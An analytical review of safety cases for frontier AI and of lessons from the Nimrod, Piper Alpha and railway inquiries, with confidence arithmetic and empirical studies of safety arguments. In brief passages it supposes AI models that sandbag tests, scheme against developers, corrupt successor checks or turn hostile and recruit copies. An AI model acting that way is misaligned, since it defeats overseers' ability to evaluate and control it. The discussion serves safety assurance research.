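One advantage of a structured argument is that a reader can work out how its doubts combine. Barrett, Fox and colleagues take a simple method for this from *Assurance 2.0*. Let C be the top-level claim and C1 to Cn the sub-claims that support it. Let W be the warrant, the statement that these sub-claims together are enough to establish C. If C holds exactly when the warrant and every sub-claim are true, and if these are independent of one another, then confidence in C is the product:

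P(C) = P(W) × P(C1) × ... × P(Cn)

Larch's safety case has three sub-claims, about attack routes, test results and what users can get out of the model. The statement that users cannot copy or retrain the model can be counted as a fourth. The warrant is that an unskilled attacker has no way to succeed if all four are true. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each of these five things should be only about 77% confident in all of them together (0.95⁵), assuming they are independent. The company's checklist for the same work shows five ticks, which don't prompt a reader to ask how the doubts behind them combine.

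Barrett, Fox and colleagues calculated overall confidence in a fragment of a published cyber safety case by multiplying the confidence in each of its seven parts. The fragment claims that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in that claim, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. With lower, made-up confidence levels, including 60% that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day, overall confidence was 20%. A complete safety case would have many more parts.

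The shortfall matters most when the claim is very strong. Buhl and colleagues' sketch claimed a risk below one in ten million per year. Suppose a reviewer is 77% confident in the argument for that claim, and that the annual risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The remaining 23% of doubt then adds a risk of about 1 in 4,400 per year, more than 2,000 times the target. Refining the one-in-ten-million figure would barely change the total, so the developer would do better to look for errors in the argument.

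C may be true even if one of the sub-claims is false. For example, there may be a route to a severe attack that avoids all ten tasks, but Larch may not help with that route either. In that case, 0.77 is the confidence in the argument, and the chance that the model is safe is higher.

The other large assumption is that the five doubts are independent. Without it, the result is still at least 0.75, which is 1 minus the sum of the five doubts of 0.05. This floor holds because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues are mistaken when they say that it also assumes independence. If all five doubts would come true together or not at all, the result is 0.95. Dependence between the steps can therefore move the result only between 0.75 and 0.95.

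A safety case that relies on several pieces of evidence for the same claim can understate the risk if they share a weakness. Suppose that two tests each have a 5% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the tests are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.25%. But if the likely cause of a miss is that the model deliberately performs badly when tested, both may fail together, and the chance could be as high as 5%. A developer who presents the tests as independent could then understate the risk by a factor of 20.

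### Critics of the numbers

For frontier AI, the formula's inputs are mostly guesses. Changing Larch's 95% to 90% lowers the overall confidence to 59%, while changing it to 99% raises the overall confidence to 95%. Few people could justify choosing one of these figures over the others, yet the choice could decide whether the model is released.

The method also gives more thorough cases lower scores. If Larch's developer split the sub-claim about users into three narrower ones about their persistence, tools and prompting, and had 95% confidence in each, the result would drop from 77% to 70%, even though the model would be no more dangerous and the case would be easier to check. A company that had to reach a certain score would have a reason to merge or delete claims, which is a form of checkbox compliance. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, allow authors to adjust the result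 by hand to reward careful argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They found that proponents usually supported a method with an example in which it gave a plausible answer, and seldom with a controlled experiment or historical study. They showed that the methods could also give implausible answers, and concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. This problem affects elaborate formulas as well as simple ones, so better mathematics alone would not solve it.

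Barrett, Fox and colleagues try to make the inputs less arbitrary by having several language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities. This makes the process easier to repeat and inspect. But the panel's estimates can be consistent and still wrong, particularly if the models were trained on similar data.

Their better reply is that the exercise is useful even when the final number is not. If a reviewer is 60% sure of one claim and 90% sure of another, raising the first to 90% would multiply overall confidence by 1.5, while making the second certain would multiply it by only 1.11. The developer learns which claim to work on next, often even when the estimates are moderately wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby would use these calculations mainly for less critical systems, and only after someone has checked the logic of the argument. Used that way, the calculations give developers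 good reason to investigate when overall confidence is low, but they are weak grounds for releasing a model when it is high.

### People find what they look for

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that engineers who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and interpret ambiguous results as favorable. She proposed asking them instead to try to show that the system is dangerous, as engineers do when they start from a possible accident and work backwards to its causes.

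The objection is awkward for supporters because the burden of proof, their first argument, also causes the bias. A developer with more to gain from proving safety will look harder for proof. The bias can also enter before the developer starts writing the safety case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe a developer who notices that its chosen test of a model's abilities is unusually difficult and replaces it with an easier one. A less careful developer would have kept the hard test and accurately reported that the model failed, though this would be weak evidence about the model's abilities.

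Supporters mostly accept the point, which is why *Assurance 2.0* calls for defeaters and a countercase. AISI likewise expects safety cases to need negative evidence as well as positive arguments. Barrett, Fox and colleagues want both internal and external challengers whose goal is to find flaws. They also provide a table of common doubts for developers to work through, with a column for ticks. It includes good questions, such as whether the team has looked for evidence against its own claim, but a busy team could tick them all quickly with little thought.

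These measures answer Leveson only if challengers lose nothing by succeeding. If an engineer has to find flaws in a colleague's case for a product they both need to sell, Leveson's remedy has been adopted in name only. Her approach also still requires a safety argument. If a team searches for danger and finds none, somebody has to explain why the search was good enough, and that explanation is an inability argument or something close to it.

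### A risk case against deployment

Different people could argue for and against a system's safety. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case, a document arguing that a system is too dangerous to deploy, alongside the developer's safety case. Buhl and colleagues discuss a version in which a third party writes the risk case for a regulator, to reduce confirmation bias. The decision-maker would then hear both sides, as a court does, and would not have to find every weakness alone.

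Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases have a poor record. They report that industry authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, reviewed and rejected them, and that Clymer and colleagues gave little detail in their proposal. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report* has since cited the proposal.

But Feakins and colleagues also say that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, an idea they trace partly to the inquiry into the loss of the Nimrod. The ministry declined to make that replacement, but it did not decide whether it would help to have an opponent write a second document. Its rejection is therefore weak evidence against the AI proposal, though it does mean that supporters cannot rely on the standing that safety cases have in other industries.

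The practical objections seem more serious. Whoever writes a risk case needs deep access to the model and enough time to use it, and a developer has little reason to provide either. A short risk case based on public documents could do harm, because the developer could easily rebut it and then claim to have survived a challenge. It is also unclear what the decision-maker should do when the safety case and the risk case are both persuasive. If the developer really bears the burden of proof, the decision-maker should withhold the model, since a persuasive risk case contains at least one doubt that the developer has not resolved.

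### When nobody can write a convincing case

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects that companies will probably fail to make high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within about four years. Such cases would justify great confidence that a system will not cause a catastrophe. To make them, companies would have to secure their models against the most capable attackers and deal with scheming, in which a model hides its aims and works against its developers. He thinks a company that could not do these things would be unlikely to slow down on its own. His views appear alongside those of other researchers in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

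Greenblatt therefore worries that some researchers are building tests that could support a safety case if the results were good but would not change anyone's actions if the results were bad. Such tests lack substance, since no decision depends on them. He would prefer work that produces clear evidence of danger, which might persuade people who are not yet worried.

Buhl and colleagues argue that a model should not be deployed if nobody can make an adequate safety case for it. The logic is hard to fault, since the difficulty of proving that a model is safe is not a reason to assume that it is. Greenblatt worries, however, that if no regulator can enforce the rule and every company expects its competitors to carry on, companies may simply lower a standard that nobody can meet. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's staff fits this worry.

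Joshua Clymer, lead author of the 2024 paper that brought safety cases to frontier AI, takes a middle position. As quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, Clymer does not expect companies to be able to give high assurance about dramatically superhuman AI for at least five years, but believes that more than 90% confidence is possible. The argument would start with an AI system that people have good reason to trust on a limited range of tasks. That system would help build and check a more capable successor, which would do the same for the next, until the last one was superintelligent. Because the reliabilities of the steps multiply, each of ten handovers would need to be about 99% reliable for the whole chain to be 90% reliable, and a single deceptive system could corrupt all the checks after it.

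Greenblatt also thinks that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because they would have to argue that a model is safe. Clymer reports the opposite experience, in which thinking about safety cases drew attention to failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. For example, a model might very occasionally turn hostile and then persuade its other copies to do the same. Clymer concluded that developers may need a varied group of models that are unlikely to fail in the same way, and says few people are thinking about this.

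Both could be right. Clymer was working out what it would take to make future systems safe, whereas an employee who writes a case for next month's launch already knows which answer the company wants. If that explains the difference, the effect of a safety case on the people who write it depends on when they write it and what they stand to lose. Clymer agrees with Greenblatt that risk reports are the better choice for now, because safety cases take more work and restrict developers more. Clymer also thinks companies would help transparency most by reporting the risks they see rather than trying to convince everyone that their models are safe.

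### Starting before the model is finished

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a bad safety case. They say engineers in their field compile a safety case by gathering evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants researchers to do. They criticize AI safety cases that developers start when the model is nearly finished.

They illustrate the alternative with a model that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The developer first finds where the hazard comes from, which is partly from dangerous material in the training data, and tries to remove that material. Some will remain because the dataset is so large, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further protections in case that training fails. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. By the time of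 release, the safety case records decisions that changed the model, whereas a case started at release can record only whether testers found a problem.

The authors also question the analogy between AI and other industries that use safety cases. Advocates recommend the method partly because those industries use it, but its record there is no reason to expect success if AI developers leave out the parts that made it useful. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which Habli also co-wrote, similarly calls for a broader case that covers a system's social setting as well as its technology, and keeps established principles such as attention to context and the ability to trace each claim.

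Feakins and colleagues' criticism is fair to much of the AI literature but less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who advise developers to sketch the safety case when they plan a training run. The sketch can then help developers choose safeguards, such as filtering the training data, while these are still easy to add. Buhl and colleagues also advise developers to track after release whether the safeguards work as well as they assumed in the safety case. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this advice but consider it too brief.

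Starting a safety case before training is difficult because nobody yet knows exactly what a frontier model will be able to do, so the first version of the argument will contain many blanks. The purpose of a general-purpose model is also usually harder to specify than that of an aircraft engine, because users keep finding new uses for the model. An early start is also in tension with Leveson's objection, because safety staff who work alongside the designers for a year can influence the model, but by the end it is partly their own work and they may judge it poorly. A through-life safety case therefore increases the need for a reader who had no part in writing it.

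### What theory alone can settle

Parts of this dispute are matters of logic. A record of completed steps cannot establish that a model is safe unless someone also argues that the steps are sufficient, and anyone who argues this has begun a safety case, whatever they call it. Likewise, a long argument whose claims are each only fairly plausible cannot justify near-certainty about its conclusion.

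Requiring safety cases can stop some unsafe releases and let others through. Suppose reviewers spot the flaw in a share *d* of the cases written for unsafe models, and management heeds a share *r* of those objections. The requirement then stops *d* × *r* of the unsafe releases, or a quarter if both shares are one half. But it also lets through a share *s* of unsafe releases that other checks used to stop, because a polished document reassured everyone or writing it took up the safety team's time. If writing the case does not itself improve the model, the requirement makes releases safer only when *d* × *r* is larger than *s*.

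Buhl and colleagues expect *d* to be high if the reviewers are good, Leveson gives reasons to think that *s* is high as well, and Greenblatt mostly doubts *r*. Argument alone can't establish how large any of them is, because all three depend on what engineers, reviewers and managers do when a launch is at stake. The longest record of that behavior comes from industries that have required safety cases for decades, and it includes their accidents.

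## What accident inquiries in other industries found about safety cases

The best-documented failure of a safety case concerns the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006, eighteen months after the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod, one caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan. The lawyer who investigated the accident found that the safety case had hidden the danger. Britain had adopted safety cases for offshore oil partly because of the destruction of the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. The judge who investigated that disaster had recommended them as a remedy.

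### The fire on Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO troops in Helmand province and had just refuelled in mid-air. Within 90 seconds the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning. They sent a mayday call and turned for Kandahar, but another aircraft's crew saw XV230 explode six minutes after the first warning, according to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013). All 14 people on board died. They could not fight the fire because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

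Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated for two years and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The fire began in a compartment where a duct carrying very hot air ran close to places where fuel could collect. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though it might have leaked from a pipe coupling. The aircraft's manufacturers had created the hazard in stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting an extra air-conditioning unit in about 1979, and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

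If the fuel did overflow, nothing on XV230 had broken. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up as regulator after the review, notes that the duct and the overflow valve both worked as designed. A mechanic checking for faulty parts that morning could have passed the aircraft. Finding the danger required someone to consider how working parts could interact, which is the kind of reasoning a safety case is supposed to contain.

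### How the safety case missed the danger

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and a project team at the ministry carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

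BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These included Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left undone. The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

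The ministry's team then had to settle the open hazards itself, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said it had graded an explosion in the compartment "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

Several statements in the safety case did not match the aircraft, as the Military Aviation Authority describes:

| According to the safety case | On the real aircraft |
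|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | It had neither |
| The duct carried hot air only while the engines were starting | It routinely carried hot air throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was partly in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

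The people who flew and repaired Nimrods at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, could have corrected these errors from experience, without a new test, but very few of them knew that the safety case existed. Anyone who wanted to see all of it had to use a single computer terminal at a BAE Systems site. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

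*The Nimrod Review*'s main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They thought they were writing down something they already knew, so the safety case became a paperwork and "tickbox" exercise. The ministry was also trying to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years. The report records that a review team had already warned in 1998 of low staffing and declining experience among those who supported the aircraft.

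The safety case failed all three conditions for substance set out in the opening section. The people who wrote it had reached their conclusion in advance, and the adviser who should have challenged it did not read it. The fleet also kept flying during the four years of work on the safety case, so permission to fly did not depend on the result.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is uncertain but plausible, because the people who wrote the safety case had already listed the hot duct as a fire hazard and needed to finish assessing it. They would also have had to notice that overflowing fuel could run back along the fuselage and re-enter it, which crews had seen on earlier flights.

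The bad safety case may not have caused the accident. The design flaws were decades older than the case, and XV230 might have burned even if nobody had written one. The case may still have done some harm, because an engineer who believed that the compartment had fire suppression would have had less reason to keep thinking about fire there. But nobody knows what other checks people would have carried out without the document to rely on.

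### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave blamed a culture of "paper safety" and thought the Nimrod case was typical of its kind. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists a dozen shortcomings that he had found in military safety cases generally. They fall into five groups:

- **The document:** it was too long, obscurely written and too expensive for the risks involved, and it gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones.
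- **The authors:** the ministry routinely hired consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and people who operated or maintained it had little say.
- **The subject:** authors dug through decades-old design papers and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age and wear.
- **The purpose:** authors wrote to comply with a rule, in a repetitive format, and argued that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.
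- **The aftermath:** auditors checked the process and not the substance, and the document then sat on a shelf.

Haddon-Cave made the same complaint about purpose as Leveson but drew a milder conclusion. He called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommended that the ministry keep them with several changes. The regulator or the armed services should write them, with a major role for front-line crews and mechanics. Each type of aircraft should have one concise case, backed by one risk register and maintained for as long as the aircraft flies. The ministry should rename them "risk cases", as a reminder that the task is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

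He would have replaced the official definition, which calls for a "compelling" argument that a system is safe, with "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Under this British legal standard, an operator must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) took a similar view of health care, where they thought safety cases would work better as an account of the risks than as a regulatory tool for proving that safety is acceptable.

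Haddon-Cave wanted regulators to be thoroughly independent, but he also wanted the regulator to own each risk case. These proposals conflict because an organisation that owns a document is badly placed to reject it.

The reforms did not fix the problem quickly. The ministry kept the name "safety case" and the demand for a compelling argument. The Military Aviation Authority's audits later found that people still understood safety cases poorly, so it commissioned research, which was completed in October 2016. Too often, a safety case was a collection of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim about safety. This was still true seven years after a scathing report on the subject, even though the ministry had accepted nearly all of the report's recommendations.

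Tim Kelly of the University of York had described much of this before Haddon-Cave reported. His article "Are Safety Cases Working?" (2008) sets out seven traps, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises in its manual. He thought the biggest was treating the document as the goal. An organisation can have a safety case report without a convincing argument, or the reverse.

Another trap is the "apologetic safety case", which engineers start after they have finished the design. If their analysis then reveals a serious flaw and the organisation finds a redesign too expensive, they have to make the best argument they can from whatever evidence exists, along the lines of "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". Kelly's remedy, which Feakins and colleagues now urge on AI developers, was to start the safety case early.

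Kelly also warned about diagrams, such as those in Goal Structuring Notation. A large coloured chart can impress readers so much that they overlook a weak argument. An author can also write "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" in a box and refer the reader to a hazard log that does not fully support that claim. On the Nimrod, the log would have shown that 40% of the hazards were open. Kelly's other traps include cases that look alike because authors force new problems into a structure that a reviewer accepted last time, and regimes that train people to write cases but not to criticise them.

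In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander call an activity probatively blind if it raises people's confidence in a system's safety even though it could not have revealed a problem. QinetiQ's sign-off is a clear example. A reviewer who has not read the reports will approve good and bad safety cases equally often, so approval is no evidence that a case is good. By contrast, if half of all cases are bad and a reviewer approves every good case but only one bad case in five, approval raises the chance that a case is good from 50% to 83%. Probatively blind work is hard for the people doing it to recognise, because they can be sincere and put in a lot of effort.

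### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

Before 1988, detailed rules governed safety on Britain's offshore platforms. These rules encouraged a compliance mentality, according to *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* (Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp). On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha restarted a pump after maintenance, and high-pressure gas liquids leaked from a faulty flange. Explosions and fires destroyed the platform and killed 167 people.

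Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990. They included moving offshore safety regulation from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and requiring safety cases. Cullen thought the people a failure would directly affect should organise safety. He saw a safety case first as a way for the company to show itself that its operations were safe, and then as part of a continuing discussion with the regulator.

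The resulting regulations took effect in 1993 and gave the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) a power that nobody had over the Nimrod. From 30 November 1995, no company could lawfully operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) reports that by March 1995 inspectors had raised 13 issues that a company had to resolve before acceptance and 575 more that might prevent it. Companies responded by installing or modifying equipment, protecting escape routes better against fire and analysing hazards more rigorously.

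HSE had accepted 225 safety cases and refused none by the summer of 1996, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996). Baily, who worked for HSE, adds that it accepted many of them only after the companies had committed to major improvements, so the lack of refusals doesn't show that inspectors approved whatever they received. A company with hundreds of millions of pounds invested in a platform has good reason to fix a problem before the regulator has to refuse permission. HSE suspected that the prospect of its scrutiny had as much effect as the scrutiny itself.

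HSE also tried to measure the effect on risk. It selected 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough figures, and compared the expected number of deaths a year before and after the companies' planned improvements. The total fell by about 70%, from 4 to 1.19. Three old and unusually dangerous platforms accounted for 82% of this reduction, while the improvements at the other ten together prevented only about half an expected death a year.

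These estimates come from the companies' own safety cases and partly cover work not yet done, so they show what engineers expected rather than how many people died. HSE also cautioned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. By March 1996, the government had made four sets of new offshore safety rules in response to Cullen, including the safety case regulations (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1996). Companies had also made technical changes straight after the disaster. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent or committed £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion in response to Piper Alpha and the inquiry, only about half of it specifically for safety cases.

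Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave more credit to Cullen's report. The researchers had the same difficulty separating the two influences, because Cullen's report proposed the regulations and companies began to prepare for them early.

The researchers also collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers, 72% of whom said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. This is weak evidence that the risks had fallen, because preparing safety cases could have raised workers' confidence even if it revealed nothing about the risks. Almost a quarter of the sample also thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to make improvements, so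 many of the workers may have been reassured by something that did not exist.

### What happened to leaks

Deaths in major disasters are too rare to track from year to year, so researchers often count leaks of oil and gas, which can lead to fires and explosions. Acheampong and colleagues studied leaks from British offshore installations between 1995 and 2011. After adjusting for each installation's type, age, location and water depth, they estimated that leaks per installation fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period.

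The paper attributes the decline partly to the principles behind the safety case regime, but its results make this hard to maintain. When the oil price is added to the model, the estimated fall shrinks to 0.8% a year and is no longer statistically significant. When the amount of oil and gas produced is also added, the estimate becomes a rise of 2.1% a year, again not significant. Oil prices rose for much of the period, so the model cannot easily separate the effect of prices from the effect of time. The cause of the decline is therefore unknown, and the results do not show that the regime failed.

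The timing also fits poorly with the claim that the regime reduced leaks. In a version of the model with a separate estimate for each year, the leak rate stays within about 8% of its 1995 level until 2004. Most of the fall comes after that, a decade after companies wrote their first safety cases. The estimate for 2011 then jumps to almost five times the 1995 level, which looks more like a quirk of the data than a real change. HSE's own counts of major and significant leaks are noisy too. i-law's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* gives 61 in 2008/09, 85 the next year and 73 the year after.

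The data begin in 1992, when the regulations were passing into law, so nobody can use them to make the most important comparison, between leaks before and after the change. If leaks had been falling since the 1980s, for instance because new platforms were better designed, that fall would look the same in this study as one caused by safety cases.

Some observers doubted that the new approach had taken hold. In the 1990s, Woolfson argued in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* that the government was undermining it by cutting regulation when it should have been enforcing existing rules.

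### What separated useful cases from paper ones

The contrast between the Nimrod and the offshore regime suggests that a safety case works better when a regulator can refuse it, but the railways show that this power is not enough. In 2001 Lord Cullen, who had earlier recommended safety cases for offshore oil, reported on a fatal train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London. Railway companies also needed accepted safety cases, but Cullen heard that these had become bureaucratic and that companies wrote them mainly to satisfy the regulations. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

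A regulator therefore needs the skill and inclination to judge the argument, and the authority to reject it. HSE's offshore inspectors seem to have had all three, judging by the issues they raised. About 85% of these concerned engineering or the analysis of hazards and risks, and only 15% concerned management systems, the part an auditor can most easily check on paper. The survey of current rules showed that no public body yet has this authority for frontier AI.

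Who writes a safety case matters because different people know different things. Another railway inspector told Cullen that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". The usual explanation is that outsiders do not know the system, which only partly fits the Nimrod. BAE Systems knew the design better than anyone, but it did not know how crews used the aircraft or how much it leaked, and the people who did took no part. A software company that writes its own safety case could make the same mistake by consulting the engineers who built a model but not the staff who handle reports of misuse.

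Even offshore, companies involved workers less than Cullen had hoped. They often hired contractors to calculate the risks, and 19% of workers' safety representatives did not know that managers had to consult them about the safety case. The regime seems to have produced real improvements anyway, so wide participation may help without being essential.

A safety case also has to change when the system or the evidence does. Offshore companies originally had to resubmit theirs every three years. They now check that the case remains "fundamentally sound", as the Health and Safety Executive's *Thorough Reviews* puts it, and send the regulator a summary. If the team behind the Nimrod's safety case had reopened their analysis after a duct ruptured in November 2004, they would have looked again at the right part of the aircraft almost two years before the fire. An annual review would have led them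 there later, so tying revisions to events may be more useful.

The evidence against long safety cases is weaker. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases were padded to justify invoices, and Cullen thought a safety case could refer to the detailed assessments without reproducing them. Shorter documents are sensible because people can't challenge a safety case they can't finish reading. However, offshore managers also complained about paperwork while they were fixing dangerous platforms. A long safety case is a nuisance for a regulator with enough engineers to get through it, but it is more dangerous when the only reader is a busy manager who will sign it after a presentation.

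### What inquiries cannot show

Inquiries begin with an accident, so they are much better at finding bad safety cases than good ones. When an engineer prevents an aircraft fire by moving a duct, there is no inquiry. An inquiry into one failure also doesn't show how many equally careless safety cases belonged to systems that never had an accident. If most safety cases in an industry are poor, most of its accidents will involve poor safety cases, even if their quality has no effect on safety.

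Investigators also know that hazard H73 turned out to matter, but in 2005 it was one entry in a long list. This weakens some criticisms of the Nimrod safety case more than others. Reasonable engineers might have misjudged the odds of a fire in one compartment, but leaving 40% of the hazards open and concealing that would have been wrong even if XV230 had landed safely.

Severe accidents are too rare for a comparison of accident rates with and without safety cases to be reliable. Woolfson counted about 400 deaths in the offshore industry over 25 years, and Piper Alpha accounted for more than two-fifths of them, so any comparison of deaths depends heavily on which period includes that disaster. Britain has had no platform disaster on that scale since the safety case regime took full effect in 1995, but this is not strong evidence that the regime works. If such disasters happened at random,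 once every 25 years on average, and the regulations had changed nothing, there would still be about a 29% chance of having none in those 31 years.

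## Surveys, interviews and tests of how people write and judge safety arguments

Researchers can study safety cases without waiting for an accident. They can look for errors in published arguments, interview the people who write and review them, or give reviewers a flawed argument and see whether they notice the flaw. So far they have done a few error searches and interviews but hardly any tests of reviewers.

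### Errors in published safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in real safety cases. They found eight public ones and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could analyse. Two came from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. One supported a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and the other treated Europe's airspace as a single system. The third argued that a layer of clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years.

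Two authors read each case separately and marked the reasoning they thought faulty. They then met to agree on which of the marked passages contained real fallacies.

| Safety case | Part examined | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer spacing of aircraft | Nine pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
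| Whole European airspace | Two pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common error in the aircraft-spacing case was to cite evidence that had no bearing on the claim. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Only one of the four supporting statements addressed this, while the others said that various parts of the training had a specification. This is checkbox compliance inside a safety case, because it treats a completed step as evidence that the step worked. The total of 29 errors makes the case look worse than it was, though, because 15 of the 16 entries in the largest category were the same inference, repeated throughout the document.

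The reviewers found mostly different errors. Judging by their tallies, they had at most 8 of the 45 in common. One reason is that reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times. But each reviewer also found two ambiguous or misleading passages in the aircraft-spacing case that the other didn't mark.

The overlap between the two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed, using the method biologists use to estimate animal populations from two catches. In the whole-airspace case, reviewer B caught about 4 of the 10 errors that reviewer A caught. If B catches 40% of all errors, B's 8 errors imply a total of 20. The reviewers found about 14 between them, so both missed about six. This assumes all errors are equally easy to notice. If some are harder, the reviewers probably missed more. A company that relies on one reviewer should therefore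 expect even a conscientious one to miss many errors.

Both reviewers found the radioactive waste case the most convincing. It was also the only one they read as ordinary text; they read the other two as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. Its writers may have been more careful, or diagrams may make errors easier to spot. Three cases are too few to tell, but the result doesn't support the idea that a formal layout produces better arguments.

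Greenwell and colleagues used these errors and five existing lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 that a reviewer can look for. One is arguing from ignorance, which means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of it. They do not count this as a fallacy if someone has searched thoroughly for such evidence. An inability argument also depends on a thorough search. Larch's 200 failed attempts at hacking tasks support its safety case only if the testers tried hard enough to make Larch succeed.

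The list is less useful for checking safety cases whose writers have a motive to reach a certain conclusion. Greenwell and colleagues assumed that safety cases contain no deliberate deception, and they left wishful thinking off the list because writers are unlikely to state it openly. They also judged only the reasoning, so they did not establish whether any of the 45 errors concealed a real danger.

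They also did not show that the list helps reviewers. In the 2006 paper, they announced controlled trials with students and professional engineers but gave no results. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005) had demonstrated the list on the same three safety cases in an earlier report with the same title. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) have since produced a similar classification for defeaters in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*.

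### Whether safety cases change designs

Engineers who have worked on safety cases should know whether writing one changed the system or only described it. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) invited 45 people to an interview for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* and spoke to the nine who accepted. The nine worked on cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft, and had 6 to 25 years of experience. Two assessed systems for a US federal certifying agency.

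Seven of the nine participants thought safety cases helped developers and assessors communicate. Three, including both software developers, said that writing a safety case made a team think more rigorously about safety. A safety analyst described noticing an assumption and asking, "But do we have evidence that it is true?" In a follow-up survey, participants gave both benefits an average importance of 3.86 out of 5. These responses support the theory that having to argue for a system's safety prompts scrutiny, but the researchers did not ask how often a checklist had led participants to ask the same question.

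There is less evidence about whether safety cases change designs. Seven participants recommended starting a safety case early and updating it often, and an academic said that constructing it "should drive design choices", but Cheng and colleagues report no example of a design that changed because of a safety case. The closest is an aerospace project whose team built its safety case from the concept stage onwards and traced each part through to the test reports. This shows good record-keeping, and perhaps that the safety case influenced the design. Cheng and colleagues also observe that early integration and a wide mix of reviewers are often recommended in the literature but rarely practised.

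Some participants worried that safety cases were too "flexible", because a manufacturer that writes its own argument can leave out an awkward subject. The assessors and developers also found large safety cases hard to navigate, which participants rated as the most serious challenge.

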